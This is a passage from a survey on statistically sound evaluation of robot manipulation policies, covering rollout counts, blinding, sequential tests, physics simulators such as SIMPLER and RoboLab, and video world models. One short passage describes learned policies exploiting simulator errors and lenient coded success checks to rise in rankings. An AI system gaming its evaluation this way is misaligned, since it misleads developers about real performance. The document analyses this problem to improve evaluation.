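If rollouts come in groups of five and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5, 25 rollouts give about as much information as 8 independent ones. Outcomes can also be correlated because rollouts share a robot setup or an operator, as Gao and colleagues note. The starting arrangements may favour one policy. In another test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, three bowl-pushing policies succeeded in 18 of 28, 12 of 18 and 13 of 19 rollouts. These rates are almost equal, but the bowl's starting positions differed between the policies, so the test doesn't show that the policies were equally good.

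The same reasoning applies to objects. A claim that a policy can grasp objects it has never seen is about objects in general, so testing one new cup a hundred times provides little evidence for it. Abuelsamen estimates that getting an interval of ten percentage points either way would require testing 93 different objects. Of the 40 papers in the survey that state how many unseen objects they used, half used ten or fewer.

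More rollouts don't remove the bias of an evaluator who knows which policy is running. Hiding the policies' identities removes this bias, and randomising their order makes the identities harder to guess. Neither measure helps if the success criterion suits one policy better.

Training produces many checkpoints, and researchers often try several on the robot and report the best result, which biases the reported success rate upward. Suppose five checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets ten rollouts. The best of the five will score 68% on average, just by chance. Researchers can remove this bias by running new rollouts of the chosen checkpoint and reporting only those.

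Even a perfect test of one checkpoint is weak evidence about the method that produced it, because training the same network again with a different random seed can produce a better or worse policy. *NoTVLA* (2025), which introduces a way of adapting VLAs to robots, says that its results come from single checkpoints and leave out this variation. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* gives a similar warning about its own results. Comparing two training methods, rather than two checkpoints, therefore requires several training runs of each method.

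The more pairs of policies a paper compares, the more likely it is to find a difference by chance. The five policies in RoboColosseum form ten pairs. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one false positive, although the chance is somewhat lower here because the pairs overlap. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.5% for each. That threshold is hard to meet with 25 rollouts per policy. On the laptop task, π0.5 succeeded 17 times and MolmoAct2 7 times, a gap of 40 percentage points. Fisher's exact test, which is conservative with small samples, gives a p-value of 0.010, above the corrected threshold of 0.005, while a common approximate test gives 0.0046, just below it. The difference between MolmoAct2's 7 successes and LingBot-VLA v2's 5 is far from significant under either test.

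### The Toyota study

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models*, by a team at Toyota Research Institute, addresses most of these problems in one protocol. The team tested whether a policy benefits from training on many tasks before specialising in one. They pretrained large behavior models (LBMs) on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then trained copies further on individual tasks. For comparison, they trained policies with the same network design from scratch on one task each.

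The real tests covered eight tasks on stations with two Franka arms. Three were short and also in the pretraining data, such as moving a kiwi to the centre of the table. The other five were long and new, such as coring an apple, slicing it and wiping the knife. For each combination of task, policy and condition, the team ran 50 rollouts on real robots and usually 200 in simulation. In total, they analysed 1,800 real rollouts and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

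They grouped the real rollouts into bundles, each with a single starting arrangement. For each bundle, an operator matched the scene to a reference image overlaid on the live camera view, ran every policy once in random order without knowing which was which, and restored the scene between runs. A change in lighting therefore affected all the policies about equally. They also aimed for tasks with success rates near 50%, because two policies that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail are hard to tell apart.

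People who had not operated the robots checked the marks for about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts, including some from earlier versions of the experiments. They disagreed with the original success mark in 2.31% of cases and with answers to the more detailed rubric questions in 6.25%. Errors of that size matter much less than the uncertainty from having only 50 rollouts, which is about 13 percentage points either way.

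The team reported a Beta posterior for each success rate and compared the policies in pairs, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of pairs within each task. They did not correct across tasks, because they thought the resulting threshold would be too strict.

Pooled over tasks, the LBMs with further training beat the policies trained from scratch in every setting, both real and simulated. On individual tasks, the advantage was less clear. Among 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, the LBM was significantly better on only 3 under normal conditions, but it was better on 10 when the lighting, textures and camera positions changed. Pretraining therefore seems to help most when conditions differ from the demonstrations. It also reduced the need for data. On a real breakfast-table-setting task, an LBM trained on 15% of the task's demonstrations outperformed a policy trained from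 scratch on all of them. But without further training on the task, the LBM was never significantly better than the single-task policy in the real tests, and it was worse in 3 of 8 comparisons.

A simple unpaired test with 50 rollouts will usually miss gaps much smaller than 28 percentage points, so many of the single-task results were unlikely to be decisive. Success rates separated the LBM from the policy trained from scratch on only two of the five long real tasks, while scores for partial progress separated them on four.

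With no correction across tasks, a 5% error rate per task could produce up to 0.8 false differences on average over 16 tasks if the policies were equally good. In the simulated tests on pretraining tasks, the LBM lost significantly on one task under normal conditions and on a different one under changed conditions. The first loss is probably real, because the robot never left its starting pose in 89 of 200 rollouts. The team found no consistent kind of failure in the second, which could plausibly be due to chance.

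After the evaluation, the team found that a coding error had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. They judged repeating the real-world tests too expensive, so they ran a smaller check in simulation. The corrected model did about as well as the original under normal conditions and better under changed ones. The real-world results therefore come from a slightly flawed model and may understate the benefit of pretraining.

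### Stopping early without cheating

A test with a fixed number of rollouts can waste robot time, for example by requiring more rollouts after one policy has won the first 15 comparisons. But stopping as soon as the result looks significant raises the false positive rate, because each check of the data is another chance to find a difference that isn't real. If researchers compare two equally good policies after each of ten equal batches and use the ordinary 5% threshold every time, they will find a false difference in about 19% of experiments.

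Sequential tests use a stricter rule that allows the evaluator to look after every rollout. The method in *Beyond Binary Success*, by Snyder and colleagues, is called N-SCORE. The evaluator runs the old and the new policy once each and gives both rollouts a score between 0 and 1, written $r_{0,n}$ and $r_{1,n}$ for the $n$th pair. A running total of evidence, $X$, starts at 1 and changes after each pair:

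$$X_n=X_{n-1}\big(1+\xi_{n-1}(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big)$$

The number $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each result counts and depends only on earlier pairs. The evaluator declares the new policy better if $X$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% error rate, and otherwise stops at a preset limit.

$X$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar, can't go into debt, and bets that the new policy is better. At fair or unfavourable odds, such a gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever holding twenty dollars. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the odds are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that $X$ ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the evaluator looks.

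With pass-or-fail marks and $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds (a win) multiplies $X$ by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old policy succeeds (a loss) halves it. $X$ doesn't change when both policies succeed or both fail. Eight wins without a loss bring $X$ to 25.6 and end the test. If there is one loss before the test ends, the new policy needs ten wins.

Earlier sequential tests for robots handled only pass-or-fail results. Gao and colleagues report that one of them saves up to 32% of rollouts, and the Toyota team used an older test of this kind for its success rates. N-SCORE accepts any score with a known minimum and maximum, such as partial progress or smoothness. Suppose both policies always fail, but the new one completes 90% of the task and the old one 60%. A pass-or-fail test would never tell them apart. With $\xi$ at 0.5, each pair of scores multiplies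 $X$ by 1.15, and N-SCORE stops after 22 pairs.

Snyder and colleagues tried the method on existing data from more than 4,500 real and 2,000 simulated rollouts. It needed up to 70% fewer rollouts than tests with a fixed sample size, and up to 50% fewer than the best sequential tests that use pass-or-fail scores. Abuelsamen highlights one comparison that took 80 rollouts with pass-or-fail scores and 18 with a continuous score. These are favourable cases, and the reduction will be small when two policies perform similarly.

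Graded scores can also rank policies differently than success rates do. A sequential test on progress could quickly and correctly put GR00T N1.7 ahead of LingBot-VLA v2 on RoboColosseum's YAM arms, even though GR00T N1.7 finished fewer tasks. The evaluator should therefore choose the score before testing, based on what matters in use, not on which score gives the fastest answer.

If a sequential test reaches its limit without a decision, the evidence was insufficient, and the two policies may still differ by a useful amount. If the test stops early, the ordinary Wilson interval is no longer valid, because the evaluator stopped when the data looked favourable. Abuelsamen recommends instead reporting a confidence sequence, a set of wider intervals that remain valid at any stopping point. *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing from comparing two policies to ranking several.

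### What published papers report

Few papers do any of this. *PhAIL* (2026), a real-robot benchmark for VLAs, reviewed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested VLAs or similar policies on real robots. Most used 10 to 20 rollouts per task and policy, and none reported confidence intervals or paired tests. The π0 paper, for example, used about ten per task, and the GR00T N1 paper used 15, three for each of five objects. *PhAIL* lists the Toyota study separately as the one recent exception.

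Thirteen papers is a small sample, but Abuelsamen's survey of 113 papers on multi-fingered hands found much the same. Of the 89 papers with a real-robot experiment, 19 don't report the number of trials, so readers can't compute an interval for their success rates. Among the 39 papers that give a count for each task or condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15. About two thirds of papers from 2025 onwards state a count, compared with three fifths of earlier papers, but the counts have not grown since 2024.

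With ten rollouts per policy, only a gap of about 59 percentage points or more would usually be statistically significant. The tests in these papers therefore can't show whether many of the smaller improvements are real. Abuelsamen quotes the Toyota team's warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

Small tests still have uses. *NoTVLA* ran 20 real rollouts per task and method and treats the results as a sanity check. Twenty rollouts are enough for that, since they can reveal a policy that doesn't work at all. The paper leaves the intervals out of its tables to save space but notes that they are wide, and it bases its main claims on large gaps and simulated tests with 100 rollouts each.

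The time that real rollouts take explains much of current practice. Under the protocol that Abuelsamen proposes, comparing two policies on three tasks, including tests on unseen objects, would take 942 real rollouts, or about 16 hours at one minute each, before repairs and scoring. Nobody has yet run the protocol. Abuelsamen adds that reviewers would have to start valuing 57 matched trials on one task above 20 unmatched trials on five, and sees no sign of this in the papers surveyed.

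## Can a physics simulator predict which policy does better on real robots?

It takes about 36 hours of robot time to tell a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% success rate, so evaluators have good reason to move some of the testing off the robot. A physics simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and the objects around it move and collide, and draws what the robot's cameras would see. It can repeat a starting arrangement exactly, and a bad policy can't damage anything real. Li and colleagues ran a simulated scene on one consumer graphics card about seven times as fast as a real rollout. But the policies they wanted to test had learned from real images and real arms, so a policy might fail in simulation only because the simulated drinks can looked wrong.

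### Getting the order right

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two widely used real test setups. In one, a Google robot handles cans, bottles and cabinet drawers. In the other, a small WidowX arm moves things like spoons, carrots and blocks. The researchers wanted simulated tests to rank policies in the same order as real ones. They did not try to reproduce each success rate or propose to replace real tests. A developer choosing between two versions of a policy mainly needs to know which is better, and a simulation can be good enough for that even if it looks artificial.

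They worked on two differences between simulation and reality. The control gap is the difference in how the arm responds to a command. A policy might output "two centimetres forward", but where the gripper ends up depends on the stiffness and damping of the joints. Li and colleagues took recorded demonstrations, replayed the same commands in the simulator, and searched for the stiffness $p$ and damping $d$ that made the simulated gripper positions $x'_t$ follow the real positions $x_t$ most closely:

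$$L(p,d)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t-x'_t\rVert+\text{(average rotation error)}$$

With settings copied from the real controller, the simulated arm missed a can that the real arm had picked up. After the search, it grasped the can.

The visual gap is the difference between simulated and real camera images. Li and colleagues pasted a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects, projected photographs of real objects onto the 3D models, and recoloured the arm. Because the Google robot's arm seems to change colour as it moves, they averaged the results over four arm colourings. They spent much less effort on the objects' physics. For most objects, they looked up the density of a common material in a search engine or asked GPT-4.

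### Two measures of agreement

Checking the order requires running the same policies on the real robot and in the simulator. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $S_i$ its simulated one, with averages $\bar R$ and $\bar S$. The Pearson correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation equals 1 only if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. This is stricter than necessary, since a simulator can rank all the policies correctly without producing a straight line. Rank correlation avoids that problem, but it treats swapping two policies the same whether they differ by one percentage point or by fifty.

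Li and colleagues therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each pair of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order, the violation is the size of the real gap between them:

$$V_{ij}=|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big],\qquad \text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}V_{ij}$$

The MMRV is each policy's worst violation, averaged over the $N$ policies. It is zero when the simulator ranks all the policies in the right order.

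In the following invented example, three simulators test the same three policies.

| | Real | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Policy B | 70% | 55% | 10% | 20% |
| Policy C | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| MMRV | | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0 |

Simulator 1 swaps A and B, whose real success rates differ by 0.10. A and B each have a worst violation of 0.10 and C has none, so the MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3 = 0.067. Simulator 2 swaps B and C, which differ by 0.50, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.50 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.333. Rank correlation is 0.5 for both, although a developer would much prefer the first. Simulator 3 ranks the policies correctly and has an MMRV of zero, but its Pearson correlation is only 0.71 because it overestimates A's lead.

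### What SIMPLER found

The original tests covered policies from around 2023. On the Google robot, these were RT-1 at three stages of training, RT-1-X, RT-2-X and Octo-Base. Averaged over three tasks, SIMPLER's MMRV was 0.056 and its Pearson correlation was 0.924. Validation error on demonstrations was a far worse predictor, with an MMRV of 0.375.

The researchers also tested which parts of the method mattered. When they spoiled the joint settings, the MMRV for picking up a can rose from 0.031 to 0.070 with one set of values and to 0.100 with another. Partly fixing the images could make the MMRV worse. For opening and closing drawers, it was 0.087 with no visual fixes, 0.142 with a real background and a retextured drawer but the original arm, and 0.050 once they matched the arm too. They suspect that mixing realistic and artificial parts confuses the policies. The guessed physics mattered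 less. Varying the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and changing the gripper's friction left the MMRV at 0.031.

The results for picking up a can show both how well the method worked and where it stopped working.

| Policy | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 after 15% of training | 92.0% | 71.0% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% |
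| RT-1 at the start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% |

The Pearson correlation between simulated and real performance is 0.976, and the simulator clearly separates the good policies from the bad ones. But it ranks the three best policies in reverse order, and the correlation for those three alone is −0.93. The overall correlation is high largely because the two weak policies score so far below the others that errors in ranking the best ones barely affect it.

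It isn't clear that the simulator ranked the top three policies incorrectly. Each policy had 75 real rollouts, and the two best RT-1 checkpoints succeeded in 69 and 64 of them. A standard test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.20, which is too weak to establish which checkpoint was better. In simulation, the same checkpoints succeeded in 213 and 257 of 300 rollouts, respectively. A developer who had only the simulated results would feel sure that full training helped, but the fully trained checkpoint had the lower success rate in the real rollouts.

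A little algebra shows when this kind of reversal can happen. Write $g_i=R_i-S_i$ for the amount by which the simulator understates policy $i$. Then

$$S_i-S_j=(R_i-R_j)-(g_i-g_j)$$

If the simulator understated every policy's performance by the same amount, $g_i-g_j$ would be zero and the order would always be right. But in the table, $g$ ranges from about 0 for the fully trained RT-1 to 21 percentage points for the checkpoint at 15% of training, and it was 28 points for a seventh policy that Li and colleagues trained on this one task. With errors this uneven, the simulator could rank two policies in the wrong order even when their real performance differs by 20 points or more. Li and colleagues note that some policies, particularly Octo-Base and the 15% checkpoint, are more sensitive than others to the remaining visual differences.

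On a task that involved moving one object next to another, Octo-Base succeeded in 35.0% of real rollouts but only 4.2% of simulated ones. In simulation, it scored just below the barely trained RT-1, which succeeded in 1.7% of real rollouts. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates for the task was still 0.855.

Changing the simulator can also change the ranking of policies that perform similarly. Li and colleagues repeated some tests in a second physics program, Isaac Sim, averaging over many random backgrounds, lights and table textures instead of matching the real room. The fully trained RT-1 picked up the can 41.0% of the time there, against 89.8% in the original program with the same kind of averaging. Results from both programs had correlations of at least 0.96 with real results, but the fully trained RT-1 ranked above the 15% checkpoint in the original program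 and below it in Isaac Sim.

The WidowX results cover only three policies, which is too few for a correlation to mean much. For stacking blocks, the correlation is 1.000, but it had to be, because two of the policies never succeeded in either simulation or reality and the third had some success in both. The third policy succeeded in 3 of 24 real trials.

SIMPLER did better at predicting large changes within one policy. On the real robot, new plain table colours lowered the success rates of two RT-1 policies by about 4 percentage points on average, and new patterned tables lowered them by about 25. In simulation, the drops were 2 and 24 points. Li and colleagues also noticed in simulation that Octo-Base depended heavily on the colour of the arm, so they wrapped the real arm in gift paper. Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29.3% to zero, while RT-1-X's fell from 76.0% to 52.0%. Because they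 ran the simulation first, this was a prediction, and it is arguably better evidence for the method than the correlations are.

### Building scenes from video

SIMPLER required a lot of manual work. Someone had to collect and resize each 3D model and build the cabinet from measurements. The pasted background also works only with a fixed camera. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this work, starting from videos of demonstrations in existing robot datasets.

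Their software first finds the camera's position by moving a virtual camera until a rendered robot lines up with the one in the video. A vision-language model then identifies the objects relevant to the task, and another model turns each cropped image into a 3D shape. The software compares views of that shape with the original image to find the object's orientation, and estimates its distance using the robot arm as a reference for scale. The vision-language model also guesses the object's physical properties. Finally, the software fills in the background behind the objects and tunes the simulated robot's joints to match the recorded motion, much as Li and colleagues did.

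This produced about a hundred scenes, including 70 from the Bridge dataset that SIMPLER's WidowX scenes also imitate. Six VLAs attempted the tasks. In 8,749 comparisons, crowdworkers watched two simulated rollouts from the Bridge scenes and chose the better one. They put π0 and X-VLA first, and automatic scores from a vision-language model gave the same ranking. That many comparisons measure fairly precisely how people rate the simulated videos, but they provide no evidence that a real robot would have behaved the same way.

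To compare simulation with reality, Jangir and colleagues ran three policies on one real task, putting a carrot on a plate. RoboVLM and SpatialVLA succeeded both in simulation and in reality, while Octo failed in both because it couldn't grasp the carrot. The shared failure is encouraging, but flipping a coin for each policy would match all three outcomes one time in eight. The test also didn't include π0 or X-VLA, so it gives no evidence about their order. Jangir and colleagues argue that a wider check would require recreating the rooms, textures and camera positions of the original videos, which is very hard to do accurately.

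Jangir and colleagues also ran the policies in their own reproduction of SIMPLER's four Bridge scenes, and every policy scored much higher there than in the 70 new ones. They argue that SIMPLER's few hand-picked scenes overestimate performance. They may be right, but errors in the automatically generated scenes would produce the same gap. If the software misjudges a carrot's shape or weight, the policy may drop a carrot that it would have held in reality. Only real rollouts could distinguish between these explanations. The policies also did much worse in scenes from two other datasets, DROID and RH20T. Jangir and colleagues see this as evidence that VLAs generalise poorly, but the quality of the reconstructions could also differ between datasets.

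*PolaRiS* (2025) also builds simulated scenes from real ones. Yang and colleagues, who designed a competing benchmark, say it takes about an hour per scene, so a benchmark with hundreds of scenes would take hundreds of hours.

### Inventing scenes instead of copying them

In RoboLab, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, an author arranges objects on a virtual table rather than copying a particular room, writes an instruction and a condition for success, and then chooses the robot, cameras and lighting. A language model can also arrange the objects. Software then turns its plan into positions, lets the scene settle under simulated gravity, and sends back an error message if an object shifts by more than about two centimetres. People wrote the benchmark's own 120 tasks, which cover things like colours, counting, stacking and spatial relations.

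In simulation, Yang and colleagues tested five policies trained only on real demonstrations from a Franka arm. The best, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of its 1,200 rollouts. When they made the instructions vaguer, its success rate fell to 15.3%. They moved the cameras on two easy tasks for three of the policies, π0.5, π0-FAST and π0. Moving the wrist camera lowered all three policies' performance more than moving the outside camera did. The paper also describes the models as robust to changes in lighting. That fits π0.5 but not π0, which succeeded in 70% of rollouts in dim light and in none when the scene was too bright. Unlike Li and colleagues, they didn't test these sensitivities on a real robot.

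The comparison with real robots uses overall benchmark results. RoboArena's pairwise comparisons on real robots covered four of the five policies, and RoboLab ranked those four in the same order. The rank correlation is therefore 1.00, while the Pearson correlation between the scores is 0.68. Yang and colleagues consider the ranks more informative because RoboLab uses success rates and RoboArena uses ratings.

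Four policies are too few to support a strong conclusion. A random ranking would match the real one one time in 24, and a rough 95% interval for the Pearson correlation runs from −0.81 to 0.99. The policies also mostly differ widely in performance, which makes them easier to rank, and three are closely related members of the π0 family. The two with similar performance, π0 and a policy based on PaliGemma, succeeded in 60 and 41 of 1,200 simulated rollouts, respectively. A simple test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.05, so even their order in simulation is slightly uncertain.

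This matters more now that the leaderboard has moved on. In mid-November 2026, the page that NVIDIA maintains for RoboLab listed 21 policies, including these:

| Policy | Simulated success | In the paper's comparison with RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | 86.0% | No |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | 57.1% | No |
| Lakeside | 51.0% | No |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | Yes |
| π0-FAST | 15.5% | Yes |
| GR00T N1.6 | 7.2% | No |
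| π0 | 5.0% | Yes |
| PaliGemma | 3.4% | Yes |

According to the page, policies rank in RoboLab as they do in the real world. The paper's comparison included no policy better than π0.5, so it provides no evidence of this for the upper half of the table. The new leaders, AMP1 and SenseNova-RoboRSI, are also a different kind of system, which NVIDIA labels "Agentic LM", whereas the four policies in the comparison are all VLAs. AMP1 appears to use depth images as well as colour. A simulator can supply exact distances, while real depth cameras are noisier, so AMP1's advantage could plausibly shrink on a real robot. AMP1 might still be by far the best policy in the real world, but we can't tell from the ranking of the four older ones. NVIDIA has paused new submissions while it revises the process.

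### A benchmark with both halves

One response is to test policies in simulation and on real robots within the same benchmark. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) does this with 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, all for two-armed robots. The simulated tasks test five abilities, including memory, precision and following unfamiliar instructions. In one task, the policy sees an object disappear on a conveyor belt and later has to pick out a matching one. Each policy gets 50 simulated rollouts per task, or 2,100 in total.

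In the real-robot tests, each policy gets ten rollouts per task, spread over three types of robot. An operator matches each starting arrangement to a reference image, and three people score every rollout blind. The same software connects a policy to both the simulator and the real robots.

Chen and colleagues say that they did not design RoboDojo to measure how well simulated scores predict real ones. The real tasks aren't copies of the simulated ones, so if a model ranks third in simulation and eighth on the real robots, the cause could be the simulator, the different tasks or the different robots. The training data also differ, with 3,500 simulated demonstrations for one half of the benchmark and 1,800 real ones for the other. A developer who uses both sets compares how well a model learns in two settings, whereas SIMPLER and RoboLab test a policy trained on real data in a simulator it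 has never seen.

Agreement between the two halves would still be useful to someone choosing a model, because it would suggest that a model that does well on one half tends to do well in general. With ten real rollouts per task, though, results for a single task are very uncertain. The real half is more reliable when its results are combined over all 18 tasks, and it directly tests what people care about, which is performance on real robots.

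### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

An evaluator can't use a correlation across policies to determine how far to trust a new policy's simulated score. SureSim, the method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), measures the simulator's error for the policy being evaluated and subtracts it. It applies a general statistical technique called prediction-powered inference.

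The evaluator draws a large number of scenes from the range of conditions that matter, say different objects to pick up, and runs the policy on all of them in simulation. For a random selection of $n$ scenes, the evaluator also runs the real robot. Let $Y_i$ be the real score in scene $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one, both between 0 and 1, and let $N$ be the number of scenes with only a simulated score. The estimate of the policy's average real score is

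$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

The first term is the simulated average over all the scenes, and the second is the average error in the scenes with both simulated and real scores. Suppose a policy scores 65% over 1,040 simulated scenes. In the 40 scenes where the robot also ran, it scored 70% in simulation and 60% in reality. The simulated score was 10 points too high, so the estimate is 55%. The 60% from the robot alone is also a fair estimate, but those 40 scenes were somewhat easy, since the policy scored 70% on them in simulation and 65% overall. The formula corrects for this.

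The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, because the second term cancels the bias in the first. A poor simulator widens the confidence interval instead. Badithela and colleagues use a betting method, related to the gambler's argument behind N-SCORE, to get an interval that is valid even for small samples.

Simulation helps only if the errors $Y_i-f_i$ vary less from scene to scene than the real scores do. With standard deviations $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ and correlation $\rho$ between the paired scores,

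$$\text{Var}(Y-f)=\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_f^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f$$

This variance is smaller than $\sigma_Y^2$ when $\rho>\sigma_f/(2\sigma_Y)$. If real and simulated scores have the same variance, the correlation must exceed 0.5. Here $\rho$ is the correlation across scenes for one policy, while SIMPLER reports the correlation across policies. A simulator could rank policies well and still be poor at predicting which objects a given policy will drop.

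Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and added up to 2,100 simulation-only objects. They evaluated two policies. One was trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested on doing the same with other objects. The other was a version of π0 trained on seven objects. The next table shows the results with 60 paired scores.

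| Test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, varied objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | About −0.05 | None |

The savings are modest but worthwhile. For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulated objects narrowed the 90% interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. Each of the policy's 60 real scores was an average over five rollouts, so this interval still required 300 robot runs. Adding more simulations soon stops helping, because the uncertainty about the simulator's error remains. When the team reused their objects to produce 50,000 simulated scores for π0, nearly all the benefit came from the first 5,000.

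Simulation stopped predicting real results when the team removed just one starting position from the test. That position was the hard one, and it was also hard in simulation. From the three easier positions, π0 did well with most objects, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. SIMPLER had the same problem with its three best policies. If a simulator reproduces only large differences, its correlation with real results is high when the test includes some and drops sharply when it doesn't.

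The guarantee also assumes that the paired scenes and the extra ones are random draws from the same collection. But the extra objects came from an online library, and the team removed those with no counterpart among the real ones. They explain that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet. If the library objects are easier to grasp than the real ones, the first term of the formula will be too high and the second won't fully correct it.

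### What the simulator counts as success

Every check in this section used policies trained on real data. This is a favourable case, because those policies had no chance to adapt to the simulator's errors. Li and colleagues cite work on robot navigation in which policies trained in simulation exploited its imperfections. A manipulation policy could do something similar, for instance by relying on a simulated gripper to hold objects at an angle where a real one would slip. It would then rise in the simulated ranking without improving on a real robot. Even if a developer doesn't train in the simulator, choosing the best of many checkpoints by simulated score favours those that happen to benefit from its errors.

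Simulated success is also only as good as the condition that somebody coded. A benchmark's author can write the criterion as a short formula about the positions of objects. For the mug and the shelf, it might be

$$c(\tau)=\mathbf{1}\big[\,|z_{\text{mug}}-z_{\text{shelf}}|<1\text{ cm}\ \text{ and the gripper is open}\,\big]$$

where $z$ is the height of the mug's lowest point or of the shelf at the end of the rollout. This condition would pass a mug lying on its side, as well as one resting at the same height on something else. Jangir and colleagues describe SIMPLER's conditions as hand-designed reward functions, and a learner could indeed train on them. RoboLab's authors compose theirs from a library of ready-made tests, such as whether one object is inside another. In one of its rollouts, the robot put the right things in a bin and added an orange that nobody had asked for, and the program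 recorded a success. RoboLab keeps a separate log of such errors.

Comparing real rollouts scored by a person with simulated rollouts scored by a program tests the physics, the images and the coded success condition all at once, so a low correlation could come from any of the three. A high correlation doesn't show that the success condition is right, because a program that counts every tipped-over mug as a success will still rank the policies correctly if they all tip mugs equally often. In the kitchen simulator that Lyu and colleagues examined, the coded checks disagreed with people's judgments, which better physics would not have fixed.

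## Can a learned model stand in for the robot or for the judge?

A physics simulator needs a 3D model of every object, an estimate of its friction and a coded condition for success. Networks trained on video can replace much of this work. A world model replaces the robot and the room by generating the images that the robot's cameras would show after each action. A success detector replaces a human judge by scoring a rollout from its images. Researchers call it a reward model if it gives graded scores. An evaluator can use either one alone, with people scoring generated rollouts or a network scoring real ones.

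### Running a policy inside a video generator

The evaluator starts with a real photograph of the scene. The policy receives the photograph and the instruction and outputs an action. The world model then generates the frame that should follow, the policy receives that frame and outputs its next action, and so on until time runs out. If the world model $f$ uses the last $N$ frames and actions, the loop is

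$$a_t=\pi(\hat o_t,\,g),\qquad \hat o_{t+1}=f(\hat o_{t-N+1:t},\;a_{t-N+1:t})$$

where $g$ is the instruction, the first frame $\hat o_0$ is real and all later frames are generated. Nobody tells $f$ how heavy the mug is or how rough the gripper is. It has only learned from recordings how images tend to change after an action. This means it can attempt things like rope and piles of small objects, which are hard to describe in equations.

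In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a small world model for each task. One person spent about six hours per task recording a two-armed robot playing with the objects, which produced about 600 episodes. Play is useful because a model trained only on successful demonstrations would have no examples of what happens after a missed grasp, and weak policies miss often. The model generates 15 frames a second at 128 by 128 pixels on one consumer graphics card.

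They tested four kinds of policy (Diffusion Policy, ACT, π0 and π0.5), using final and intermediate checkpoints. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping a pile into a tray. Each policy attempted each task from the same 20 starting arrangements in the world model and on the real robot. Policies could earn partial credit. For the mug, a policy earned one point for grasping it and one for placing it. For the block, the score was the highest overlap with the target at any moment, so pushing the block back out of place did not lower the score.

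Real and generated scores had a strong positive correlation on all four tasks, though policies tended to score slightly higher in the world model than in reality on every task except block pushing. Wang and colleagues argue that the world model is still useful for choosing between policies, because one that does much better there will probably do better on the robot too. That seems fair for large differences. But 20 rollouts can leave a score uncertain by up to 20 percentage points either way, so the experiment is too small to show whether the world model ranks similar policies correctly. The intermediate checkpoints also probably widened the range of performance, as the barely trained RT-1 did for SIMPLER, and a wider range makes a high correlation easier to get. The starting arrangements came from the same distribution as the world model's training data, so the test doesn't cover unfamiliar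 scenes.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) did test unfamiliar scenes. They fine-tuned Veo 2, a general video generator, on a large set of robot recordings. The resulting model generates the views of all four robot cameras together, so that they show the same scene. The team ran eight checkpoints of a Gemini Robotics policy in this model on five tasks for a two-armed robot, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors or were in Spanish. People marked each eight-second rollout as a success or a failure. The team reports that the world model ranked the checkpoints accurately and that its success rates were lower than the real ones but had a strong linear correlation with them.

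They then used an image editor to change the starting photograph, adding a coloured cloth as a background, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or a new object for the robot to handle. Another version of Veo filled in the other camera views. To check the predictions, the team recreated the edited scenes with real objects. The study used more than 1,600 real trials.

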